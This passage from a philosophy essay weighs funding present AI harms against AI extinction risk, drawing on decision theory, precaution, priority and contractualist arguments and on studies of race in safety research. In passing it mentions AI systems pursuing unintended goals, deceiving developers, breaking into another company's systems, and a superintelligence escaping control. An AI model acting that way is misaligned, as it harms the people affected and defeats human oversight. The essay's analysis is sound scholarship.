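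Score = (1 − α) × highest expected value in the range + α × lowest expected value in the range

The number α runs from 0, for a complete optimist, to 1, for a complete pessimist. If the fund applies this formula to the lives it saves, the least-good rule is the case where α equals 1. Programme A scores 100 whatever α is. Programme B scores 24,000 when α is 0 and 0.8 when α is 1. It falls below 100 only when α exceeds about 0.996, so even a fund with an α of 0.99 would choose the research. If the fund applies the formula to total deaths instead, it chooses the research whenever α exceeds about 0.004. Emil can use this model to support the audits only if he is extremely cautious about the fund's own results or argues for a much lower range for Programme B.

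Greaves and colleagues also argue that donors who are cautious in this way can do worse as a group. Suppose one ball will be drawn from each urn, and two donors each choose an urn to bet on. One donor wins if the ball from her urn is black, and the other wins if the ball from hers is red. A winning bet on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a winning bet on the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10.5. If both donors choose the same urn, one of them must win, so together they are certain to do 10.5 lives' worth of good with the unknown urn but only 10 with the known one. Yet if each is averse enough to uncertainty about her own result, both choose the known urn.

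The example depends on one bet succeeding exactly when the other fails. Funds that backed rival approaches to AI safety might be in a similar position if one approach were certain to work, but perhaps none will. The philosophers argue only that such preferences do not express pure benevolence, meaning a concern that the world should go as well as possible. They do not call the preferences immoral. A person may want her own life to have a visible effect, and a public body may owe taxpayers some evidence that their money achieved something.

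The audits are also a less safe choice than the example suggests. Greaves and colleagues point out that near-term programmes have highly uncertain long-term effects too. The outcome of saving 100 patients looks certain only because the example leaves out everything that happens afterwards.

### Reasons to give the claim no weight

A better defence of Emil's rule starts with the burden of proof, which Narayanan and Kapoor place on people who use high estimates to argue for restrictive laws. In a note to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they add that they would apply the same standard to anyone who used low estimates to justify restrictions. They also point out that, with billions of lives at stake, even a 1 per cent estimate that nobody can support might seem to justify enormous spending or a halt to AI development.

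The argument has little force for the fund, since neither of its programmes restricts anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of possible estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. This resembles the least-good rule, since it tests a policy at the bottom of the range. The audits pass this test, but research whose only benefit is to reduce extinction risk does not. A reader of the essay asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high, which is closer to the worst-loss rule. Some measures could pass both tests, but neither of the fund's programmes does.

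Emil next argues that there is no end to the fears that people cannot put a probability on. Nobody can calculate the chance that aliens will land or that an experiment will have some unimagined effect. If every such fear counted, a fund that followed the worst-loss rule would have no money left for anything else. The fears would also conflict. The philosopher Neil Manson objects to extreme versions of precaution because the precautions might themselves lead to catastrophe. For example, a government that halted AI development to prevent extinction might prevent the discovery of a treatment for a future pandemic.

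Emil is right that a fund cannot respond to every imaginable possibility, but even without probabilities it can separate fears that have some evidence behind them from fears that have none. An announcement that aliens will land within ten years comes with no evidence. If a spaceship had already landed, officials would still have no past cases to calculate the danger from, but they would be foolish to ignore it. To use the alien comparison against extinction risk, Emil would have to show that the evidence about AI is as poor as the evidence for the announcement.

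A related criticism is older than the current dispute. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objected to how people discussed the ethics of nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. Writers would begin with something that might become possible, then drop the "if" and describe a consequence that demanded attention at once. His clearest example is about ageing: if medicine could make people immortal, withholding it might be as bad as murder. In the shortened version of this argument, anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however remote its success.

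Arguments about extinction can take the same form. A writer may begin by supposing that someone builds a superintelligence and end by treating its escape as an emergency that parliament must address this year. Nordmann's version of the trade-off premise is that ethical concern is scarce and people waste it on incredible futures while current technologies need their attention. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not consistently find this trade-off among the public, but they did not test how professional ethicists, Nordmann's main target, spend their time.

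Nordmann did not reject every warning about the future. He contrasted the pattern he criticised with the claim that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues. That warning led people to ask whether current trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them, which are questions about the present. Some work on extinction risk, such as experiments on why existing systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, is similar. A detailed story about how a superintelligence would outwit an army is much closer to what he criticised. He would also want more evidence than a rising graph, since he thought people were wrong to extend the steady improvement of computer chips to all of technology.

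One of his examples now looks less remote. In 2007 he listed the proposal that lawmakers should change criminal law to hold machines responsible as they became more autonomous. AI agents broke into another company's systems in 2026, so someone has to decide who is responsible for what such agents do, whether or not they accept that proposal. A future that seems incredible can become an ordinary policy question within twenty years, and people who refused to discuss it beforehand would have to start from nothing.

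The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied more broadly to Nordmann in 2008. She argued that banning unacceptably speculative topics would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She thought it matters little whether a topic is speculative, and that people should direct their efforts to whatever would produce the most value. In her view, a sufficiently terrible outcome may be worth preparing for even if it is very unlikely.

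Roache's argument works well against the idea that speculation is wasteful in itself. But it gives the fund no way to compare saving 100 lives for certain with an outcome of unknown probability, because working out which option has the most value usually requires some idea of how likely each outcome is. Nordmann has a similar difficulty, because he needs to tell credible futures from incredible ones, which is also a rough judgement about likelihood.

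### When precaution is reasonable

The precautionary principle, used in environmental policy, offers another answer to Emil. Its weaker versions hold that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective measures, and its stronger versions hold that uncertainty about a serious harm is itself a reason to act. Even the weaker versions are hard to reconcile with Emil's rule, although officials can often roughly estimate a danger they are not certain about.

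The stronger versions seem to demand precautions against everything. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to avoid this by limiting when decision-makers should choose the option with the best worst case. He adapted three conditions from John Rawls, who had used them to argue for his principles of justice, and added the last one below:

1. Decision-makers have no reliable information about the probabilities.
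2. They care little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable results.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The more convincingly Emil argues that nobody can estimate extinction risk, the better that risk meets the condition in Gardiner's principle that reliable probabilities be lacking. Hardly anyone would dispute that extinction is unacceptable, but whether it is realistic is much more controversial. Thorstad's objections to the arguments about power-seeking could make one route to extinction less credible, even without an estimate of its probability.

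The condition about gains counts against using the principle to choose Programme B, because the fund would give up the lives of 100 patients, a loss that should matter to everyone. Programme B also guarantees no acceptable minimum, since it removes only one part in 10,000 of the extinction risk. Gardiner's principle fits decisions in which caution provides real safety while sacrificing little. A requirement to test powerful models before their release might qualify, if testing works. A worldwide halt to AI development might provide more safety, but people who expect AI to transform medicine would say it gives up a great deal.

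Other philosophers doubt that a single principle can do this. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle captures people's intuitions about the central cases. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices in navigation capture those intuitions better, and that such practices cannot be ranked from weak to strong. If this is right, the fund cannot rule out precaution merely because Programme B fails Gardiner's conditions.

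*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends attention to worst cases differently, arguing that the precautionary principle is better justified by aversion to risk than by aversion to unknown probabilities. A government that accepted this could give extra weight to the worst outcomes even when it knew how likely they were. Emil's question of whether anyone can estimate the risk would then matter less, because a reliable estimate would not remove the reason for caution.

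### An American rule that asked for evidence

Gardiner's principle needs some way to decide which threats are realistic. The United States government had one for environmental harms. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, wrote regulations for cases where an agency lacked important information. If the agency wanted to go ahead, it had to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was.

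Many agencies and companies complained. In 1983 the council proposed guidance that would limit the requirement to harms above some initial threshold of probability. Some critics warned that this would weaken the study of unlikely but severe harms, and the council withdrew the proposal. In 1986 it issued a new rule abolishing the worst-case requirement. It explained in the Federal Register (1986), the government's official journal, that the requirement could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation", much the same complaint as Emil's about unlimited fears.

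The new rule still covered low-probability catastrophes. An agency had to say what it did not know and why this mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and assess the possible harm by methods that scientists generally accept. It could leave out pure conjecture, but it had to report responsible opposing views, so it could not just pick the theory that suited its project. Some people asked the council to make agencies state how likely each harm was. The council refused, but encouraged agencies to do so when the figures were relatively reliable.

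A government therefore broke Emil's rule by considering harms without requiring anyone to state their probability. A federal court had reasoned similarly in 1973, when it held that an agency need not "foresee the unforeseeable" but could not avoid its duty simply because the work involved some forecasting.

The rule counts against Emil only up to a point, because it applied only to harms that were "reasonably foreseeable". In the law review note *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, Weiss reads the rule as replacing worst-case analysis with a probability threshold. The council instead agreed with a commenter that missing information triggered the duty and that scientific credibility was a standard for the analysis that followed. Weiss has a point, since nobody can call a harm foreseeable without some sense of its likelihood. But a rough sense is much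 easier to justify than a choice between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in a million.

An official who applied the 1986 standard to AI would find credible evidence for parts of the extinction argument. Developers have documented systems that pursue unintended goals, and agents have broken into another company's systems. The evidence for the remaining steps, in which such systems disempower or kill everyone, is mainly theory and scenarios. The official would have to report Thorstad's criticisms alongside it. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether the whole argument passes. Even if it did, they would only have to study the danger and publish their findings, because the act requires agencies to consider harms but does not dictate their decisions.

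The rule no longer applies. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had directed the council to issue binding regulations. The council removed all its regulations under the act the following month and made the removal final in January 2026. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) gives as the reason that the council lacks the authority to bind other agencies without that order, not that studying unlikely catastrophes was a mistake. The act remains in force, and agencies must still follow their own rules, according to Harvard Law School's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. Many agencies rewrote those rules in 2025. In May of that year the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' reasonable conclusions in reviews under the act, so an agency that dismisses an unlikely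 catastrophe as conjecture will probably be harder to challenge.

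## Reasons of justice for putting present harms first

Judith, the fund official who votes on grounds of justice, thinks the people AI already harms have the stronger claim, so she needs neither an estimate of extinction risk nor a rule for acting without one. Many critics agree with her, but their reasons differ, and an objection that defeats one may not affect the others.

### The people who make the claim

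Joy Buolamwini is a computer scientist known for a 2018 study, written with Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial face analysis made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from her book published by MIT Technology Review in 2023, she argues that systems with demonstrated harms are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones because they are real. She borrows the idea of structural violence from the sociologist Johan Galtung, who used it for the damage institutions do by keeping people from what they need. An algorithm that denies someone health care or a home can shorten their life, even though it does not look violent. She opposes putting AI into weapons, though not because she expects a superintelligence. She also thinks that talk of hypothetical dangers draws money and lawmakers' attention away from existing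 ones, which is the trade-off premise.

"More dangerous because they are real" makes better sense as a claim about what people owe to those who are already suffering than as a claim about expected value. As the latter it would be wrong, since a large enough possible loss can outweigh a small certain one. Buolamwini calls the people already suffering "the excoded". In The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), she names Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid, whom police falsely arrested because of AI, and adds that "no one is immune".

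Some critics combine this claim with doubts about extinction. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, for example, write in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real threat is existing dangers such as wrongful arrests, not AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". *Outlaw AI’s 'Jim Code' Now*, an October 2026 editorial in the Black newspaper Chicago Crusader, makes the claim without expressing those doubts. It backs two members of Congress who want to ban superintelligence, and says that Black Chicago "cannot wait on the end of the world". It cites the case of Michael Williams, a 65-year-old who spent nearly a year in jail because of an alert from a gunshot detection system. According to the editorial, the software had labelled the sound a firecracker until an employee changed the label. Chicago paid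 him $500,000 in March 2026.

### Race in AI safety research

In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva and Oduro go beyond individual cases and ask whose harms a whole research field studies. They stated in advance which results from the 69,290 conference papers they analyzed would contradict their argument. A language model sorted the papers into ethics, safety, reliability and everything else. A second version of the model then read the 8,374 likely ethics and safety papers more closely and confirmed 4,226 as ethics and 2,182 as safety.

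Eight of the safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. Across both fields, 254 papers focus on race. Only three of these describe racial harm as a safety problem, and 55 per cent of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5 per cent of all the papers. Some of the 254 concern damage done by safety measures. Researchers found that toxic-language filters, and training meant to make models behave well, worked badly for speakers of African American English, but they presented these findings as ethics research.

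Silva and Oduro warn that their finding that research on race counts as ethics is "partly true by construction". They told the models to put research on social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem in the most advanced models. They offer three checks that they say do not depend on these labels: how often safety papers mention race, which words each abstract uses for racial harm, and where the papers appeared. The first does depend on the labels, because the definition determines which papers count as safety papers. The other two are better evidence. Silva and Oduro also report that none of the 91 safety papers on harmful and untrustworthy outputs, a category that explicitly includes bias, treats race as a main topic.

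A model from another developer gave nearly the same race labels. One of the researchers judged the 131 cases in which the two models' labels differed, and agreed with the original label in 96. Nobody checked these judgements. The models were given only abstracts, so the labels would miss a paper that discusses race only in its main text.

Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, are about the catastrophic dangers that dominate the public warnings, such as systems that deceive their developers or help people make biological weapons. Most study how models work inside, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave. Ethics research, like safety research, rarely names Black communities, doing so in 77 abstracts, under 2 per cent of the total, although Silva and Oduro think the true number is higher. The study is good evidence of neglect, but whether that neglect gives present harms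 a claim to come before extinction risk is a moral question that a count of papers can't settle.

### Extra weight for the worse off

One such reason is that help matters more when it goes to people who are badly off. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family could move to a city where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb where the first would flourish. The healthy child would gain much more from the suburb than the other would from the city. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the worse-off child, even though this does less good, but that this urgency "may be outweighed".

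Parfit separates two ideas that could explain Nagel's judgement. One is that inequality is bad in itself. This oddly implies that a disaster that killed everyone would be good in one respect, because it would end inequality among the living. The other, which Parfit calls the priority view, avoids this implication. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whether or not anyone else is better off.

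The fund can build this into its arithmetic by giving people weights. Suppose each of the 100 patients whom Programme A saves counts ten times as much as a well-off person. The eight billion people whom Programme B protects can't all count once, since many of them are also poor or ill. If one person in nine is as badly off as the patients and everyone else counts once, the average weight is two. With p as the probability of extinction, the two programmes are equal when:

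100 × 10 = p × 1/10,000 × 8,000,000,000 × 2

This gives a p of 1 in 1,600, or 0.0625 per cent, compared with 1 in 8,000 without weights. Giving the patients extra weight therefore makes the audits the better choice over a wider range of estimates, but not all of them. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent, the research is still the better choice by about six to one.

| Weight of each patient | Average weight of everyone else | Break-even probability | Choice at 0.38 per cent (superforecasters) | Choice at 3 per cent (AI experts) |
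|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 8,000 | B | B |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1 in 4,400 | B | B |
| 10 | 2 | 1 in 1,600 | B | B |
| 100 | 2 | 1 in 160 | A | B |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 16 | A | A |

In the second row, half of humanity is as badly off as the patients, and most of the effect of the weights disappears. This reason therefore gives less support to the audits if many people are badly off than if the patients are unusual. The weights matter more if the research is less effective. If it removed only one millionth of the risk, then on the AI experts' 3 per cent the research would come out ahead without weights, by 240 lives to 100. With weights of ten and two, the audits would come out ahead by 1,000 to 480.

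The priority view gives no reason to set the weight at ten rather than three or 300. Parfit admits a similar difficulty for people who balance equality against the total amount of benefit. He writes that they have no principled way to compare the two and can only say that a particular decision seems right.

A more serious objection is that everyone who died in an extinction would lose as much as the patients would. If the fund weights people by how badly off they would be without its help, all eight billion should get the same weight as the patients, and the break-even probability goes back to 1 in 8,000. Judith can reply that the patients are worse off beforehand, because they face near-certain death while everyone else faces a small chance of it, and that many of the patients have had harder lives. Philosophers disagree about how to apply the priority view when outcomes are uncertain. In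 *The Priority View*, McCarthy defines it in a way that essentially involves risk and defends the principle behind it, but concludes that the view itself fails. Parfit's *Another defence of the priority view* (2012) discusses how much actual benefits matter compared with expected ones.

### Stopping wrongs and preventing possible ones

Judith may care less about how badly off the patients are than about what the insurers are doing to them. Parfit describes a view on which injustice always involves wrongdoing, so the complaint is about how a situation came about, not the situation itself. On this view, a patient who dies because an insurer let an algorithm wrongly refuse her care has a complaint that a patient who dies of an incurable disease does not. A society that knows about the refusals and lets them continue is tolerating a wrong, whereas extinction by AI is a wrong that nobody has yet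 committed.

But endangering people can also wrong them. A driver who races past a school at 100 miles an hour wrongs the children even if he hits nobody. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to the Chicago Crusader. If he is right, the companies are wronging eight billion people today, and the duty to stop present wrongs covers those people too.

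Judith can reply that Programme B would not stop the gamble, because it pays for research that makes the gamble slightly less dangerous while the companies carry on. A law that made them stop would better address Coxon's complaint. She can also reply that a driver's wrong depends on how likely he is to hit someone, and that nobody has shown the danger from AI to be comparable. But this second reply makes the argument depend on the probability of extinction, which it was supposed to avoid.

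Who has the duty also matters. The Dutch tax office was itself wrongly accusing parents of fraud, and an institution has a much stronger duty to stop its own wrongs than a charity has to stop someone else's. A charity might reasonably care only about how many people it can save, just as a coastguard with one boat would hardly leave two swimmers caught in a current to save one whom an attacker had pushed in. A government is in a different position because it licenses insurers, runs police forces and writes the rules that both follow. The duty to stop wrongs is therefore a better reason for a parliament to regulate facial recognition first than for a private fund to choose the audits.

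### Repairing the effects of past oppression

Some present harms continue older ones. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, explains in The Indian Express' *‘Ethics precedes regulation’* that marginalised people are less represented in the data AI systems learn from, so the systems are worse at predicting what they need. The US health algorithm that measured need by past spending similarly passed over Black patients, without anyone having to dislike them.

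The political philosopher Iris Marion Young calls such cases structural injustice. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) says it occurs when the combined actions of many people and institutions put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving others power or plenty. It can happen even if everyone follows accepted rules and pursues ordinary goals. Her main example is clothing factories. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, who dealt with an exporter in the Philippines, who hired a contractor, who used smaller factories and people sewing at home. Companies in such chains were under pressure to keep costs low, and the workers at the end endured long hours and illegally low pay. Young thinks everyone who contributes to such a process shares responsibility for changing it, including shoppers who meant no harm.

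Young holds that duties of justice come from the connections between people who affect one another's lives through shared institutions, and that being human is not enough to create them. This could explain why an American insurer, its customers and its regulators owe more to patients whom the insurer's algorithm fails than to strangers in general.

Young's account less clearly supports repair. She calls her kind of responsibility "more forward looking than backward looking", and separates it from legal liability, which identifies and penalizes the guilty. Her account gives people a reason to change how hospitals and insurers treat Black patients, but compensation for past treatment needs a different argument. Some readers think she is too lenient on the guilty. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that her model plays down the blame that Americans deserve for re-electing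 George W. Bush and so continuing the Iraq war. Critics of AI who want to hold particular companies responsible for particular harms might share this worry.

Young's definition also partly fits extinction risk. In the usual account of how AI could cause extinction, companies and governments follow accepted rules, compete with one another and together produce a danger that none of them wants, while a few firms grow rich. So someone who accepts Young's definition could work on either problem. But the patients belong to a group that institutions have treated badly for generations, whereas humanity as a whole has no such complaint against AI companies.

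An opponent can grant all this and point out that extinction would kill both the people society owes repair and anyone who could provide it. Judith can answer that delay also does irreversible harm, since the patients who die this year will never benefit from a fairer system. If repair had to wait until humanity was safe, it might never happen, because humanity will probably always face some danger. The opponent's point is stronger, and Judith's weaker, when extinction is both likely and near than when it is remote.

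### Actual people and possible victims

In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach criticise longtermism, a view popularised by the philosopher William MacAskill, which holds that the hundreds of billions of people who might live in the future vastly outweigh the eight billion alive today. They contrast the "certain gains" of improving life for people alive now with the uncertain gains of protecting future generations. They ask how much anyone should sacrifice now for "hypothetical future beings", and point out that money spent preparing for future pandemics cannot also treat today's preventable diseases.

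This objection is strong against a fund that counts every person who might ever live, but weak against the two-programme fund, which counts only people alive today. By "possible victims", Kaspersen and Wallach mean people who may never exist, not living people who may never be harmed. If AI killed everyone within ten years, as some researchers fear, nearly all the dead would be people alive now, including Judith's patients. The objection becomes stronger the later extinction might happen, because more of the victims would be people who are not yet born today.

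Judith could instead rely on the difference between certain and possible harm. If the chance of extinction is 3 per cent, Programme B lowers each person's risk of dying by three in a million, but each of the 100 patients dies if the fund chooses B. Judith might compare individuals' claims one at a time, and then no one who misses out on a three-in-a-million reduction in risk has as strong a complaint as a patient who is left to die.

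Comparing people one at a time seems to rule out most public safety measures, which is a well-known difficulty. A road improvement that lowered everyone's risk of dying by three in a million would save about 24,000 of the world's eight billion people, and few would turn it down to save 100. Those 24,000 are as real as the patients, although nobody can say in advance who they are. But extinction differs from road accidents in a way that helps Judith's case. Road deaths happen largely separately, so the improvement would almost certainly save thousands of people. In an extinction everyone dies together, so Programme B has three chances in a million of saving everyone and will otherwise save nobody. A person who thinks only actual victims have claims could therefore support the road improvement and still reject the research.

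The patients are not quite actual victims either, because the audits save people whom an algorithm would otherwise refuse care next month or next year. People the algorithm has already harmed need compensation or another chance of treatment, which audits do not provide. The patients differ from the victims of a possible extinction mostly in that the harm to them is almost certain, while extinction is unlikely. Expected value already accounts for that difference, so Judith would have to explain why it should matter any further. Another question is whether any such claim could hold no matter how likely extinction became.

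### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told Rolling Stone that machines much smarter than people were "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva and Oduro quote him to show how much depends on who defines the threat. They argue that researchers and companies separate catastrophe from mere bias by who is harmed, not by how severe the harm is. AI companies write the safety frameworks that decide when they must take extra precautions, without public deliberation or consultation with the communities that AI harms. An editorial in the Chicago Crusader makes a similar complaint about a law that Illinois passed in July 2026, the first in the United States to require independent audits of AI. The editorial says the audits, which begin in 2028, will check only whether the machines might end the world, not "whether they are ending us".

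Companies may instead draw the line by the number of deaths per event. A framework that covers only events that could kill thousands of people at once would leave out wrongful arrests, whatever the race of the people arrested, and mass unemployment, which could hurt people of every race. Silva and Oduro can answer that counting deaths per event is itself a choice. Under such a framework, biased decisions about care that killed a few patients in each of a thousand hospitals would never count as a catastrophe, although the total could be just as large.

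Even if the process is unfair, it might have reached the right answer. Parfit distinguishes justice that requires only a fair procedure, such as a lottery for something that can't be divided, from justice that also has a separate standard for the result. If Judith cares about procedure, she should want the patients to have a say in what the fund does. But suppose the fund gave them half the seats on its board, and the new board chose the extinction research because the patients wanted to protect their children. Judith could no longer object to the choice on grounds of procedure.

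The fairness argument also applies to extinction risk. Hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives might be at stake have a say in how fast AI companies build more powerful systems. *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Maya Wiley, who leads The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, asked at a conference whether everyone in society gets the opportunity to help shape AI. A campaigner against extinction risk could ask AI companies the same question. Kaspersen and Wallach ask the more pointed question of who gets to decide who must sacrifice, and when. That question is hardest to answer for a small group of donors who choose Programme B, because the patients who die as a result never agreed to the choice.

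### Which reasons depend on marginalised victims

Judith's vote seemed to express a single position when the only fact that changed was whether the patients were well-off. Changing two other facts shows how much her reasons differ. In one case, the refusals result from bad luck, not injustice. In the other, insurers will not start using the algorithm for another twenty years.

| Judith's reason | The patients are well-off and not marginalised | The refusals are bad luck | The harm starts in twenty years |
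|---|---|---|---|
| The worse off deserve extra weight | Fails | Holds | Holds if those patients will be badly off |
| Society should stop wrongs now under way | Holds | Fails | Fails for now |
| Society should repair the effects of past oppression | Fails | Fails | Holds if the algorithm would continue that oppression |
| Actual people have stronger claims than possible victims | Holds | Holds | Much weaker |
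| People should have a say in what counts as a catastrophe | Weaker, since well-off people are more often heard | Holds | Holds |

Extra weight depends on how badly off the patients are, which is not quite the same as whether they are marginalised. A poor white patient would qualify for it, and a rich Black patient might not, although she could still have a claim to repair. The duty to stop wrongs and the claims of actual people don't depend on who the victims are.

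The Florida man who sued the police over a false facial recognition match in 2026 is white. If the police wronged him, the duty to stop wrongs covers him just as it covers a Black man arrested in the same way, and Buolamwini's remark that no one is immune includes him. But that duty alone gives critics no reason to put racist errors before other errors, and many critics consider that priority essential to their claim. To defend it, they need to give extra weight to the worse off or appeal to the repair of past oppression. Of the five reasons, extra weight is the only one the fund can include directly in its calculations, where a high enough estimate of extinction risk outweighs it.

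## Whether justice can outrank any probability of catastrophe

Judith says the patients come first whatever the probability of extinction. Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't justify a claim that strong, and it's unclear whether any of her other four possible reasons does. If she means her claim literally, she needs a rule that holds however high the estimated risk is.

### Lexical priority

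A rule of this kind gives one claim lexical priority over another, which means the first must be met in full before the second counts at all. The political philosopher John Rawls, who made the idea well known in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), compared it to the order of words in a dictionary, where "azalea" comes before "baby" whatever their later letters are. Rawls gave basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, this priority over economic gains. A government that followed his principles could not take away some people's liberties to make everyone richer, however large the gain.

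Rawls conceded that such a strict order could not be right in general. He thought it workable only if the first claim made limited demands that a society could meet, because otherwise the society would never get to the next claim. A state can grant everybody freedom of conscience at once, but it can't finish dealing with present AI harms, because new systems cause new wrongful refusals and arrests every year. A fund that had to end all those harms first would never pay for research on extinction.

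The standard objection to lexical priority is that it lets a small claim of justice outrank any other kind of claim, however large. If the audits saved no lives and only spared one patient a wrongful one-week delay in getting a hearing aid, the strict rule would still require the fund to prevent that injustice before spending anything on reducing extinction risk.

The rule also requires Judith to choose the audits however likely extinction is. At 1 per cent, when Programme B would save 8,000 lives in expectation, many people might agree with her. At 90 per cent, it would save 720,000 in expectation. Even if the research were certain to remove the whole 90 per cent risk, rather than one ten-thousandth of it, Judith would still have to choose the audits, and the 100 patients she saved would probably die with everyone else.

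Lexical priority is also hard to apply when the benefits of the audits are uncertain. An audit might have only one chance in 10,000 of preventing a wrongful refusal. If even that chance takes absolute precedence, the fund will spend all its money on preventing ever less likely injustices. If it doesn't, Judith has to say how likely an injustice must be before it takes precedence. She would then be taking probability into account for injustice but not for extinction.

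### Weaker kinds of priority

Judith can fall back on a priority that holds only up to a threshold. Even Robert Nozick, whose theory of individual rights is among the strictest, declined to say whether people may violate rights to avert a catastrophe. Judith could say, for example, that the patients come first unless the research would save more than 1,000 times as many lives in expectation. The research passes that threshold when extinction is more than 12.5 per cent likely.

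| Probability of extinction | Lives saved by Programme B in expectation | Strict lexical priority | Priority up to 1,000 times as many lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 8,000 | A | A |
| 20 per cent | 160,000 | A | B |
| 90 per cent | 720,000 | A | B |

This is a more believable position, but Judith can no longer say "whatever the probability". She also has to explain why the threshold is 1,000 and not 100 or 10,000, and why the fund should change its priorities between 12.4 and 12.6 per cent. A threshold on the ratio of benefits can at least handle small injustices. If she said instead that justice comes first until extinction is 5 per cent likely, the delayed hearing aid would still take priority over a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

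Another, weaker position is to divide tasks between institutions. A judge does not adjourn a discrimination case because the court's budget would do more good in a pandemic laboratory. Similarly, a civil rights agency could put victims of discrimination first, whatever anyone thinks about extinction risk, as long as some other body deals with that risk. If the fund exists to protect patients, Judith can say that Programme B is not its job.

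This lets Judith ignore the probability of extinction in her own work. But a parliament has to decide how much money each body gets, and it can't do that sensibly without some view of how likely extinction is. If the probability were 90 per cent, it would probably move staff and money out of the civil rights agency, as governments do in wartime. Dividing tasks also helps less if nobody else is working on extinction, because Judith then can't assume that someone is covering it.

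### Comparing claims one person at a time

Judith might do better to insist on comparing individuals' claims one at a time, without adding lives together. According to T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if people could not justify it to everyone it affects. In one of his examples, a technician named Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match, and helping him would briefly interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon thinks a bystander should help Jones, however many millions are watching, because each viewer would lose only a few minutes of football and viewers cannot combine their small complaints into one that outweighs his.

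Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, applies this reasoning to charity. (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation.) When outcomes are uncertain, the post measures each person's claim by how much an act improves that person's prospects. For example, Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1 per cent chance, and a rescuer can remove either Amy's danger or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation and helping Amy only half a life, but Amy probably has the stronger claim, because nobody else stands to gain nearly as much.

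The philosopher Johann Frick defended this approach in 2015. It explains why governments may vaccinate millions of children even though the vaccine will almost certainly kill a few of them. Each child has better prospects with the vaccine than without it, so the programme can be justified to each of them beforehand.

Emma Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025) describes a choice much like the fund's. A donor, Arthur, can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or for AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for each of a country's 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, but it would improve each citizen's chances by only one in two million. Curran concludes that anyone who refuses to add different people's claims together must treat the patients.

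She reaches the same result by looking at outcomes instead of prospects. The citizens, unlike the victims of road accidents, would all die together or not at all. Arthur's donation would almost certainly save nobody, so the citizens' claims are still very weak.

### How much each person stands to gain

If the probability of extinction is 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' median estimate, Programme B would improve each person's chance of survival by about 1 in 2.6 million. That gives each person a very weak claim compared with a patient's. The improvement is larger if extinction is more likely or the research achieves more, as the table shows.

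| Probability of extinction | Each person's gain if the policy removes 1/10,000 of the risk | Each person's gain if it removes a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 per cent | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 2,600 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 90 per cent | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 11 |

Curran suggests a way to tell whether a claim is too weak to count against a much stronger one. In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road, and nobody else is near. Crossing would carry a very small risk of being killed, but most people think he must cross. If avoiding a given risk does not justify refusing to save a child, then claims to avoid that risk should not compete with the claims of people who are dying.

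By this test, a gain of 1 in 2.6 million doesn't count. Programme B could never give anyone a gain of more than 1 in 10,000, even if extinction were certain, and Harry should probably still cross the road at that risk. Judith could therefore keep her vote whatever the probability of extinction, but the reason would be that this particular research achieves so little, which is unrelated to justice.

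A policy that cut a 10 per cent risk by a tenth would be different, because it would spare each person a 1 in 100 risk of death, and few people would blame Harry for refusing to run a risk that large. Many philosophers who reject adding up trivial claims still allow adding up claims similar in strength to those they compete with. On their view, eight billion claims of this size would amount to 80 million lives and would easily outweigh the patients' claims.

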